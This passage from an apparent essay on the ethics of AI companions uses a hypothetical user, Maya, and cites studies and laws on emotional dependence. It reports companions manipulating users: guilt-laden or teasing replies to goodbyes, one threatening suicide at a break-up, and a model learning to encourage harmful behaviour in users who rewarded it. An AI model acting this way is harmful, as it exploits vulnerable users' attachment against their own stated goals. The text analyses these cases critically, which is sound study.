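Manipulation is harder to judge. On one common account, it is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. The goodnight message fits this account well, because it gives Maya no reason to stay and plays on her reluctance to leave someone who seems to want her company. Praise is a less clear case, since a deserved compliment gives her accurate information. But praise she would have received whatever she had done gives her none, so it bypasses her judgement whether or not anyone at the company intended it to. The ethics of choice architecture covers whether nudges and defaults do the same.

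Her attempts to cut down are the best available evidence of whether she endorses her desire for the chats. At least twice she wanted not to act on that desire, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She might still approve of half an hour's comfort after a bad day. If so, only the first half-hour of the three hours is fully her own choice.

### A minor and a person in crisis

If Maya were 14, the case for leaving her alone would be much weaker. Mill excluded children from his principle. A 14-year-old can repeat that the assistant is only software, but she has had few close relationships to compare it with, and her approval today is a poor guide to what she will value at 20. She also has less practice resisting appeals to stay. More of the duty to protect her therefore falls on her parents and the company.

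The company first has to know that she is 14. OpenAI has introduced software in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18. Any such system will misclassify some adults as children and some children as adults, so protecting minors will restrict some adults' freedom. A single cut-off is also crude, because a 17-year-old, unlike a 12-year-old, has most of an adult's capacities.

An adult user who tells an assistant at two in the morning that he wants to die may be well informed and competent on most days, but despair can distort his judgement for a few hours. Mill argues that a passer-by may seize a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Where the danger is uncertain, Mill says, a warning is enough unless the person is a child or too agitated or absorbed to think clearly. The same reasoning supports interrupting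 the conversation to direct the user to human help, but not restricting his account for the next year.

Safeguards meant for emergencies can easily spread to ordinary unhappiness. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the subject was "sensitive and emotional topics", whichever model the user had chosen. Those words cover a break-up as well as a suicidal crisis. In 21% of the posts with explicit demands in Wu's collection, users opposed this sort of intervention in the model's behaviour. They had a point, since most sad people can still decide whom they want to talk to.

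### Preferences that the product helped to form

Suppose Maya stops trying to cut down on using the assistant. A year later she says her friends were hard work and the assistant understands her better. She now seems to endorse the habit, but that may be a result of the habit itself. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models increased people's wish for AI companionship, which gives this worry some empirical support.

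VentureBeat reports a critic's argument that users' campaign against GPT-4o's retirement was itself evidence of the problem, because it showed how well the model had pleased them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a paper that tests users' complaints about the newer models, suggests interpreting the protests as grief caused by attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capabilities.

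Attachment clearly played a part, but the critic is too quick to infer manipulation from the protests. People also campaign to save libraries and football clubs, and users would also have protested against losing a model that was thoroughly good for them. If we treat protest as proof of manipulation and silence as proof that users don't mind, nothing they do can count in favour of keeping the model. Grief can also be a reasonable response to losing something valuable.

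Trusting the preferences Maya had before she started doesn't help either. Parenthood changes what people want, often in ways their younger selves would have found dull, but nobody concludes that parents' love for their children isn't real. How the change came about matters more. The philosopher John Christman proposed in the early 1990s that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process. Applying this test to Maya means explaining to her how the company trained the model and why the goodnight message appears, then asking whether she still approves.

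Yun and colleagues did something similar in their month-long study. The companion had a hidden goal for each conversation, and the researchers revealed these goals in interviews afterwards. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. The same product can therefore pass this test with one user and fail it with another. With only 22 participants, the study is too small to show how often each reaction would occur among users generally.

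Maya could also test her approval by taking a few weeks off from the assistant and then reconsidering. Missing it at first would prove little. If she was relieved to be without it after a month, her earlier approval would look like a product of the habit. If she still wanted it back, knowing how it worked and having seen more of her friends in the meantime, others would have little reason to overrule her. A person's statement that she is happy with things as they are is much weaker evidence if she cannot manage the break at all.

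### Chatbots as fiction

Even if Maya's choice is her own, the company may still have done wrong. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest philosophical argument for this. It starts from the puzzle of why people are still moved by a chatbot they know is not a person.

Their answer uses Kendall Walton's theory of fiction as make-believe. In a children's game, a cup can be a prop that stands for a stethoscope. The text of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* is also a prop, which directs readers to imagine a prince with epilepsy without believing he exists. A chatbot's text is a prop too, but it changes in response to what the user writes, so the user and chatbot make up the fiction together. Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman, set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and described the personality she wanted. The chatbot added that Leo had two other lovers.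 Ayrin said she did not believe Leo was real but that he had real effects on her life.

Voinea and colleagues then compare chatbots with novels and video games in four respects:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete until publication, almost none afterwards | Sets the rules and can change them later | Sets the persona and limits and can change them later, but users steer the replies |
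| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Adapts to each user |
| User's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within the rules | Helps to write the fiction |
| Experience | Separate sittings with natural stopping points | Usually has clear entry and exit points | Can continue at any hour, alongside the rest of life |

If a novelist is rarely to blame for what readers do, an AI company might at first seem even less to blame, because it has less control over the words. Goethe chose every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, the 1774 novel that people linked to a series of suicides, whereas no developer chooses every word that a chatbot sends to Maya.

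Voinea and colleagues reject that conclusion. They hold someone responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. Goethe could not watch his readers or alter the copies they had bought. Game developers can do some of this. Riot Games, for example, uses data from *League of Legends* to identify abusive players and intervene. AI companies can go further by analysing individual conversations as they happen and updating the product quickly. They can foresee that some users will become attached, even though they cannot predict which ones.

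The products' design adds to this responsibility. Unlike a novel, which has covers and chapters, an AI companion appears in a window much like the one people use to message their friends. It remembers past conversations, simulates empathy and may say that it missed the user yesterday. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction because the design weakens the barrier between the story and real life, and they presume that commercial incentives explain the design. A company that makes it harder for users to separate the story from real life cannot excuse itself by pointing out that they helped to write the story.

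Proposed remedies include clearer reminders that the chatbot is fictional, displays of time spent, limits for minors, and less use of memory and first-person language. If grave harms continued despite serious efforts to prevent them, the company might have to withdraw the product.

The argument from foresight and control is persuasive, but the theory of fiction contributes less to it than the paper suggests. Maya talks about her actual job and friends. She can know that she is talking to software and still be unable to stop, so a reminder that the assistant is fictional would only repeat what she already knows. The company's ability to foresee and prevent her loss of sleep would matter just as much if nobody thought of the assistant as a character.

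The paper's conclusion is also stronger in the abstract than in the final section. The abstract holds companies morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, while the final section makes their responsibility depend on whether they took reasonable steps to reduce risks they could manage. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion, because a company that tested its product carefully and removed the features that caused trouble would not be to blame for every user who became lonely.

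Developers can also use their control badly. Voinea and colleagues cite Replika's restriction of erotic role-play as an example of a company responding to harm, since its chatbots had been sexually harassing users. But other users mourned the same change as a death. A company that can change a relationship overnight is responsible for that change as well as for the original design.

### Whether the power to monitor creates a duty

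Voinea and colleagues concede that monitoring often misreads sarcasm, idiom and context. Serious dependence is also rare, which raises the share of alarms that are false. How much these errors matter depends on what the company is trying to do. It has to recognise that Maya in particular is in trouble before it can interrupt her conversation and suggest that she call a friend. But it can remove the goodnight message knowing only that the message keeps some users up against their own wishes. Imperfect monitoring is therefore a much better excuse for failing to help an individual than for leaving a harmful feature in place.

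The paper's account of where the duty comes from has a deeper problem. It treats a company's ability to monitor as one ground of its responsibility, then recommends monitoring as a way to fulfil that responsibility, and adds that monitoring creates obligations to act. If the duty arose only when a company monitored, a company could escape it by not monitoring, and the most careful companies would carry the heaviest burden. If the ability to monitor were enough, a telephone company would be responsible for what callers say to each other, because it could listen in.

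An AI company, by contrast, produces one side of the conversation. Its basic duty comes from releasing a product with foreseeable risks, and monitoring is one way to learn about them. Voinea and colleagues come close to this view when they say that a company is also responsible for risks it can anticipate from the design alone. Monitoring data can still add to the duty, because a company that has seen people stay up later after the goodnight message can no longer claim it didn't know.

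This framing also leaves room for privacy. Maya confides in the assistant at night, and constantly analyzing what she says would intrude on the person the analysis was supposed to protect. A company can learn a good deal from pre-release tests, surveys, and trials that users choose to join. It would then need to read fewer private conversations, but it would also miss some people in urgent danger.

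The argument applies less well to a model whose weights anyone can download. If OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights, as the July coalition requested, it could no longer update or withdraw the model. The company's position would be closer to Goethe's, although publishing the weights would still have foreseeable effects. Users would gain the lasting access they want, and much of the responsibility for safeguards would pass to whoever ran the copies.

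### Blame is not a fixed quantity

How responsible a person is for an outcome depends on how much she contributed to it, how freely she acted and what she could have foreseen. The fact that someone else is also responsible doesn't change any of these. Much of the public argument commits what philosophers call the pie fallacy. It assumes that every harm comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that a larger share for the company leaves a smaller one for the user.

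Suppose two neighbours both hate a tree. On the same night, each pours enough weedkiller on its roots to kill it, without knowing about the other. Neither can claim to be only half responsible because the other also poisoned it. If each had poured half a lethal dose, each would have contributed less and would arguably be less responsible for the tree's death. But that would be because the dose was smaller, and the same would be true if the other half had leaked from a drum.

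If an internal email showed that the company knew what the goodnight message did and kept it because it increased use, the company would be more to blame than if it hadn't known. Maya's responsibility would stay the same, because the email wouldn't change what she knew or how hard it was for her to leave. If her friends had warned her several times and she had ignored them, she would bear more responsibility, but the company would have no better excuse for the message.

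The company's conduct can also reduce Maya's responsibility in another way. If the message exploited her reluctance to leave and made it harder for her to act on her own judgement, she acted less freely and is less to blame for staying. An illness that weakened her control to the same degree would excuse her equally. Her responsibility therefore depends on how the product affected her information and self-control, not on whether the company is guilty.

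Compensation normally has to add up to the loss, and courts have rules for dividing it. A court that reduced Maya's damages by 30% would be deciding who pays, but the reduction would not show that the company was 30% less to blame for sending the message.

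## The ethics of designing the choices users face

When a user types goodnight, the assistant's reply will affect what the user does next. It could wish them a good night, ask about their plans for tomorrow or plead with them to stay. Even silence would have some effect. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term choice architecture for the setting in which people make choices. In *Nudge* (2008), they argue that anyone who designs such a setting will influence people, even without wanting to.

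Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a school cafeteria. Children take more of whatever they see first, so any arrangement of the food favours some dishes over others. The manager could arrange it at random, for profit, or so that the children eat better. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the last option and call it a nudge, meaning a feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or much altering people's financial incentives. Putting the fruit at eye level is a nudge because, unlike a ban on cake, it leaves every option available.

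### What the lack of a neutral design excuses

If no design is neutral, the company cannot claim that it merely left the decision to Maya, because it chose, or let its training process determine, what she would read as she was deciding whether to stop.

A company can't show that its influence on users is no worse than any other just by pointing out that some influence is unavoidable. However a surgeon describes the risks of an operation, her words will affect whether the patient agrees, but she still may not choose them to fill her schedule. Some replies are also closer to neutral than others. Maya has just said what she wants to do, so a simple "goodnight" leaves her decision as it was, while a plea tries to reverse it.

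In 2010, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch further objected that an accidental arrangement of choices may sway people as strongly as a planned one, but only a planned one puts somebody else in control. By that reasoning, a behavior that training produced by accident counts as planned once the company notices it and decides to keep it.

### Telling a nudge from manipulation

Thaler and Sunstein borrow a publicity test from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. A company could apply the test by asking whether it would print its reason for sending a message below the message itself. "We send this because it keeps people here longer" would look bad under a goodnight message. The test is fairly weak on its own, though, because a supermarket will readily admit that it puts sweets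 by the till to sell more of them.

Another test is whether people can easily ignore a nudge. Almost anything in a chat window passes if ease is measured only in clicks, since the user can close the window. But closing it just after the chatbot has asked a question can be socially uncomfortable, because it can feel like walking out on someone.

It also matters whose goals the influence serves. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which is close to requiring that people endorse the nudge on reflection. A company may profit from a nudge that meets this standard, as a pension provider does when automatic enrolment helps people save. Problems arise when the company's interests conflict with the user's.

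The last test is whether the influence exploits a weakness. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that targets vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. Manipulation works without the person understanding what is going on, unlike persuasion, which offers reasons, or coercion, which openly takes away the acceptable alternatives.

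The requirement that manipulation be secret is doubtful. A relative who sighs that he will just sit here alone in the dark is openly trying to make you feel guilty, but he is still manipulating you. Susser and co-authors' definition could perhaps cover Maya's case, because she sees the plea but not why the product sends it. It seems simpler to say that secrecy makes manipulation harder to resist but isn't essential to it. California's legal definition of a dark pattern doesn't require secrecy either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on chatbots and children, explains that an interface qualifies if it has the substantial effect of subverting or impairing the user's autonomy or choice.

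### When the choice architect is a conversation partner

A cafeteria manager has to pick one layout for the whole school. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudge" for systems that give each person a different layout and keep changing it. Such a system records how each person responds, adjusts what they see next, and pools everyone's data to improve its predictions.

A chatbot can go further because it can respond to the user's objections. If Maya writes that she has work in the morning, its next message can address that. People also bring to the conversation habits they learned from dealing with one another. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if neglected. Owners looked after it even though they knew it wasn't alive. The sociologist Sherry Turkle concluded that such objects push people's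 "evolutionary buttons".

The publicity test is harder to apply to AI than to a cafeteria, because outsiders can't inspect millions of private conversations, each worded differently. Adapting conversations to each user also makes users' weaknesses easier to exploit. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the few simulated users who would reward it for doing so.

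There is more theory than evidence about tailoring to individual users. The best experiments on chatbot goodbyes used the same fixed messages for everyone, and those messages worked on people who had used the chatbot for five minutes.

### How companions respond to goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and the rate passed 50% among the longest conversations on some platforms.

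The researchers then audited six companion apps, collecting 200 replies to goodbyes from each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none, so the average for all six was about 31%.

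The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing a physical attempt to hold the user back. GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, so the audit measures how the apps behave, not how often people encounter this behaviour. If the farewell rates from the earlier data held on the five apps, between 4% and 9% of conversations would contain a manipulative goodbye, and heavy users would see more of them.

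To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and each received one of six replies at random. They could use a prominent button to leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies, with the neutral one worded more plainly, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

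| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
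| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic prolonged the chat. The increase in messages sent ranged from 0.43 standard deviations for the plea to 1.31 for the teaser about one more thing, which also added 82 seconds to the chat. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement is correct, but the baseline was tiny because most people sent nothing after a neutral farewell.

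The teaser kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. It worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. In the first experiment, anger also led people to write more, usually to tell the chatbot off. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75% of the people in them repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite.

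The comparison is imperfect because the neutral reply closed the conversation, whereas most of the others invited an answer. A friendly question about tomorrow's plans would probably have kept some people talking too, so part of the effect may come from leaving the conversation open. The participants also said goodbye because the software prompted them to, not because they were tired. Their politeness and repeated attempts to leave suggest that they were doing more than chatting idly, but a fairer test would have included a harmless question among the replies.

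The table's last column suggests that customers would leave a manipulative app only if its tactics were crude. A company worried about losing customers would drop the arm-grabbing and keep the teaser, which holds people longest and does not hurt the company's reputation. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But participants in his own study rated all five tactics, including the teaser, as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they did notice it to some extent, though they did not hold it against the company.

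### Companions that resist a break-up

The participants in the experiments had no prior relationship with the chatbot. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

Participants' AI companions asked a follow-up question at the end of nearly every reply, so the conversation had no natural place to stop. Some companions also asked for reassurance. When a student complained to ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then asked about its worries. Another participant said her companion blocked her when they quarrelled. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay.

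The worst case involved a companion that criticised a young woman's clothes and threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. She said the experience left her afraid to try another.

Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interface patterns that use people's impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. An exit button isn't enough to counter these patterns because, unlike ordinary dark patterns that hide the button or add steps to it, they make people reluctant to press it.

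The study is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. It had only 16 participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, and all the participants chose which excerpts to share. Whether companies designed these companions to hold on to people is also less clear than the paper suggests. Chen and Hiniker spoke to users, not developers, and the companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on a mentally ill figure in a book. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the goodbyes come from training, developers' instructions or something nobody planned.

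Flourish shows that a companion can let its users leave. Knox and colleagues found a gentler precedent in the Tamagotchi. Some of the creatures grew up, found a partner and moved away if their owners raised them well. An ending like that lets the user stop without feeling that they have abandoned anyone.

### Changing the user or changing the product

A government worried about these goodbyes could help users resist them or stop companies from sending them. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein call the first approach the i-frame, for individual, and the second the s-frame, for system. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, which appeared online in 2022, they argue that their field has focused too much on the individual.

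They give two main reasons. The first is that interventions aimed at individuals tend to have small effects. In trials run by two American government nudge teams, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found an average gain of only 1.4 percentage points. The second is that such interventions suit companies that profit from the existing system. The oil company BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which draws attention to people's own habits rather than the energy supply. In an experiment by Loewenstein and two colleagues, offering people a green-energy nudge made them less willing to support a carbon tax.

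Defenders of nudging have several replies. Nudges and changes to the system can support each other, since people who have struggled with a habit may be readier to vote for a rule. The two also overlap, as automatic pension enrolment is both. In the carbon tax experiment, the loss of support disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. Whether a measure works also has to be tested case by case, and an industry's liking for it does not show that it fails.

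The charge partly fits how chatbot companies have behaved. In August 2025 OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users gentle suggestions to take a break during long sessions. These help users notice the time but don't change the conversation. According to 9to5Mac (2025), OpenAI said it measures success by return visits, not session length. That is better than rewarding long sessions, but a user who comes back every night because she can't cope without ChatGPT would also count as a success.

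### Disclosure and break reminders

New York and California both passed laws on AI companions in 2025, and both rely heavily on notices. New York's law has applied since November 2025. According to the text in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), companies must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The law does not require companies to suggest taking a break.

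California's SB 243 came into force in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, requires companies to show users they know to be minors a notice at least every three hours, reminding them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Companies must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.

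The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes an earlier draft that went further. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, and to send the three-hourly notices to all users. The committee's later summary of the enacted law does not mention the ban on encouraging use. *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a Fudan University report by Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026), concludes that existing law and bargaining with industry limited what American legislators could do about emotional addiction, especially for adults. Chater and Loewenstein would predict this, although worries about free speech or unclear wording could also explain why the clause was dropped.

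Notices that a chatbot is not human address a mistake that few users make. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few people fail to realise they are talking to an AI and that knowing it does not change how they respond. In an opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people may confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could deepen the attachment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that a reminder could also make an isolated person feel lonelier. In the most extreme cases, the two researchers warn, it could encourage thoughts of dying to join the companion.

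Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have good evidence that knowledge does not prevent attachment, but their claim that reminders cause harm is still a hypothesis. They call for research into when to send reminders and when not to.

Break reminders could work differently, because they prompt users to make a decision instead of giving them a fact. There is still little evidence on whether they reduce the time people spend talking to an AI. OpenAI could find out by withholding them from a random group of users and comparing how long each group stays. The three-hour interval is also so long that a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night may never see one.

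California has since moved towards changing the product. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In the version that a committee considered in July, the default limits were one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and only a parent could change them. That version also directly targeted the manipulative goodbye by requiring companies to prevent chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks or suggesting that they need to return frequently.

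OpenAI supported the law, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, that industry always prefers to change the individual. But a coalition of trade associations opposed the July version unless legislators removed requirements it considered too burdensome.

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act protects adults too. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies when the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic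 situation.

De Freitas and colleagues say that the farewell tactics fit the Act's description of manipulation. They may well fit, but that would not be enough for a ban. In the experiments, people stayed a minute or so longer than they meant to, which is hardly significant harm. A regulator would need evidence that the tactic, repeated over months, damaged someone's health, finances or relationships. The Act therefore looks better suited to the companion that threatened suicide than to the teaser, even though the teaser is more effective.

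### Maya's goodnight

The message asking Maya to stay fails most of the tests fairly clearly. The company would be embarrassed to explain it in public. The message puts the company's interest in her time ahead of a goal she stated a second earlier, and it exploits her reluctance to leave. Whether she can easily resist it is the least clear. She can put the phone down, but she has tried twice to cut back, and the message arrives just when she is trying to stop.

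Yet the message probably accounts for little of the three hours a day she spends with the assistant. The plea in the experiment kept people for 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell. At that rate, hearing it every night would add under three hours a year to her total of nearly 1,100. She may be more susceptible than a stranger after four months of nightly talks, but even if the message restarted the conversation for half an hour one night in five, it would add only about 37 hours a year. The company is to blame for trying to override her decision, even if it gained little time. Much more evidence would be needed to claim that the message caused her to lose her friends.

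The notices would not help her much. At 34, she is too old for California's break reminders. In New York, if the law covers her assistant, she would be reminded that it isn't human, which she already knows, at the start of the evening and perhaps again around the time she says goodnight.

A better design would start earlier in the evening. Xin and colleagues recommend "protective friction", meaning obstacles that give people a chance to reconsider. The assistant could let Maya choose a bedtime at dinner, when she isn't in the middle of a conversation. As bedtime approached, it could stop ending its replies with questions, and when she said goodnight, it could say goodnight back. The company could explain this on the screen, and she could switch it off the next day if she disliked it.

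## What addiction research says about control and blame

Letting Maya choose at dinner when to go to bed makes sense only if she is likely to want something different at midnight. Addiction researchers have long studied why people do things they had decided not to do, and they disagree about how much control such people still have. This matters because the harder it was for Maya to stop, the less she deserves blame for staying up.

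### Disease or choice

*Alternative Models of Addiction* (Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, 2015) describes two main views of addiction during much of the twentieth century. Some people saw it as a moral failure that deserved judgement, and others as a brain disease that left no choice. Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, made the best-known case for the disease view in 1997. Nora Volkow, who became director in 2003, developed it further. On their account, repeated drug use strengthens the pull of cues linked to the drug, dulls other rewards and weakens the brain systems involved in self-control. The first use may be a free choice, but later use is largely a symptom, so responsibility falls mainly on those who can provide treatment or restrict supply.

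The psychologist Gene Heyman calls addiction a disorder of choice, in which people respond to incentives but keep taking the option that is better now and worse in the long run. In *Addiction and Choice* (2013), he reports that most people who meet the criteria for addiction stop using illegal drugs by about the age of 30, usually without professional help. They tend to stop for ordinary reasons, such as money, trouble with the law and wanting their family's respect. He also argues that a change in the brain doesn't show that somebody has lost the ability to choose, because all behaviour has a biological basis. His view leaves more responsibility with the user, and some with anyone who arranges the incentives.

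Lee Robins found that only 5% of American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam were still addicted in the first year after they came home. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* treats this finding as evidence that addiction is partly voluntary. But the soldiers had also left behind the war, their suppliers and most of the places they associated with the drug, so their recovery shows the influence of surroundings at least as clearly as the power of choice. Maya can't leave her surroundings as easily, because she also uses the assistant for work.

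In *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) defend the disease view against the recovery figures, arguing that people can recover from a disease without treatment and that compulsive drug use can coexist with sensitivity to other rewards. This is a fair reply, but it makes the word "disease" less informative about blame. If people with the disease can sometimes stop for a reward, the diagnosis alone doesn't show whether one of them could have stopped on a particular night.

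Brain scans are unlikely to settle the matter either. Lewis (2017), in *Addiction and the Brain*, argues that the brain changes seen in addiction resemble those that follow any strongly motivated and often repeated pursuit, including falling in love. *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a researcher's commentary in Claims Journal, states that heavy chatbot use leads to neural patterns associated with addiction. If Lewis is right, those patterns might just as well reflect ordinary attachment, which makes it hard to use them to diagnose addiction to an AI companion.

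Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, conclude that the medical and moral views are both mistaken, although each is right about something. Maya's case suggests how. She chooses every message she sends, so nothing compels her in the way a seizure compels a movement. She could probably also stop tonight if somebody offered her $1,000, but that doesn't show that stopping is easy when nobody is paying her.

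### Rational addiction and wanting without liking

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy went further than Heyman. In their 1988 theory of rational addiction, people take into account that using something today will make them want more of it tomorrow and may harm them later. An addict may be unhappy and still prefer the habit to the pain of giving it up. The theory predicts that news of a future price rise will reduce use today, because today's use builds a habit that will soon cost more. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman later found this pattern in American cigarette sales.

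If Maya were a rational addict, the company would owe her little beyond honest information, since she would already have weighed everything else. Her failed attempts to cut down suggest she isn't one, because a rational addict would have no reason to abandon a plan unless her circumstances changed or she learned something new. The cigarette evidence also doesn't prove that smokers are content with their smoking. In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed that people with poor self-control can look ahead to a tax rise too.

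In 1993, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory to explain how someone could pursue something she no longer enjoys much. They argued that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system overreact to drug-related cues, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or fades. Some of the evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine. They would not seek out food, but their faces still showed the usual signs of pleasure when researchers put sugar in their mouths.

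On this theory, whoever controls the cues has a good deal of responsibility, because a notification could revive the craving in a person who had sincerely decided to stop. Kirk and colleagues found that people's liking for a warm AI faded while their attachment persisted. This fits the theory, but questionnaires can't show that the participants' dopamine systems had changed.

### Present bias

A simpler explanation needs no theory of the brain. Present bias means giving immediate rewards extra weight in a way one's earlier or later self rejects. Economists such as David Laibson have described it with a formula that, leaving out the small discount for each further day of delay, is:

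value = what happens now + β × (everything that happens later)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and a person with no present bias has a β of 1. Suppose that Maya's is 0.6, that a long chat tonight is worth 5 to her, and that it will cost her 7 tomorrow in tiredness and a cancelled lunch with a friend. At midnight the reward is immediate and only the cost lies in the future:

5 − 0.6 × 7 = 5 − 4.2 = 0.8

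The result is positive, so she chats. When she plans the same evening a day ahead, both the reward and the cost lie in the future:

0.6 × 5 − 0.6 × 7 = 3 − 4.2 = −1.2

The result is negative, so she decides to go to bed. She then breaks that plan because the chat's pleasure has become immediate, not because she has learned anything new about it.

Small changes to the product can change Maya's decision. If a less flattering assistant lowered the reward of chatting from 5 to 4, the midnight sum would be 4 − 4.2 = −0.2, and she would go to bed. If she were less biased towards the present, with a β above 5/7, or about 0.71, she would resist even the flattering version. So with these numbers, her weakness of will and the assistant's design are both necessary causes of the lost sleep.

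The formula also helps explain why useful tools go unused. If Maya knows about her bias, she will welcome a lock she can set in advance, but if she believes she will just go to bed tomorrow, she won't see the need for one. Economists call people who know about their bias sophisticated and those who don't naive. A company that offers only optional limits will mostly help the sophisticated.

If Maya regrets the chat the next day, that is a reason to trust her plan, because her judgements before and after agree and only the one she makes during the temptation differs. If she never regrets it, there is less reason to put the plan above her choice at midnight. People who plan a strict diet on Monday may underrate the pleasure of Saturday's cake, and Maya knows better at midnight than at breakfast how lonely she feels.

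The best evidence that this happens with digital products comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on social media, video and web browsing on their phones. The researchers paid some of them, chosen at random, to use these less over three weeks. They also gave some participants, again chosen at random, a tool for setting daily limits that took effect the next day.

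The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After they ended, people still used their phones less, by 19 minutes a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day for the next three, which suggests that part of the use was habit. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, even though they came with no payment. People who expect to follow their own plans have little reason to restrict themselves in advance. From a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of the use they studied.

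By the same estimate, people would have chosen more than two-thirds of that use even with perfect self-control. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, and people who volunteer for a study of screen time may be more eager than most to cut down. A similar trial with an AI assistant would indicate how much of their AI use people would rather do without.

### Responsible but not blamed

The philosopher Hanna Pickard adopts the choice theorists' view that people with addictions keep some control. In *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* (2017), she points out that some quit abruptly, and others go through withdrawal on purpose to lower their tolerance and make their next bout of drug use cheaper. Treatments that offer small prizes for clean urine samples work better than standard counselling. None of this would make sense if addicted people had no control.

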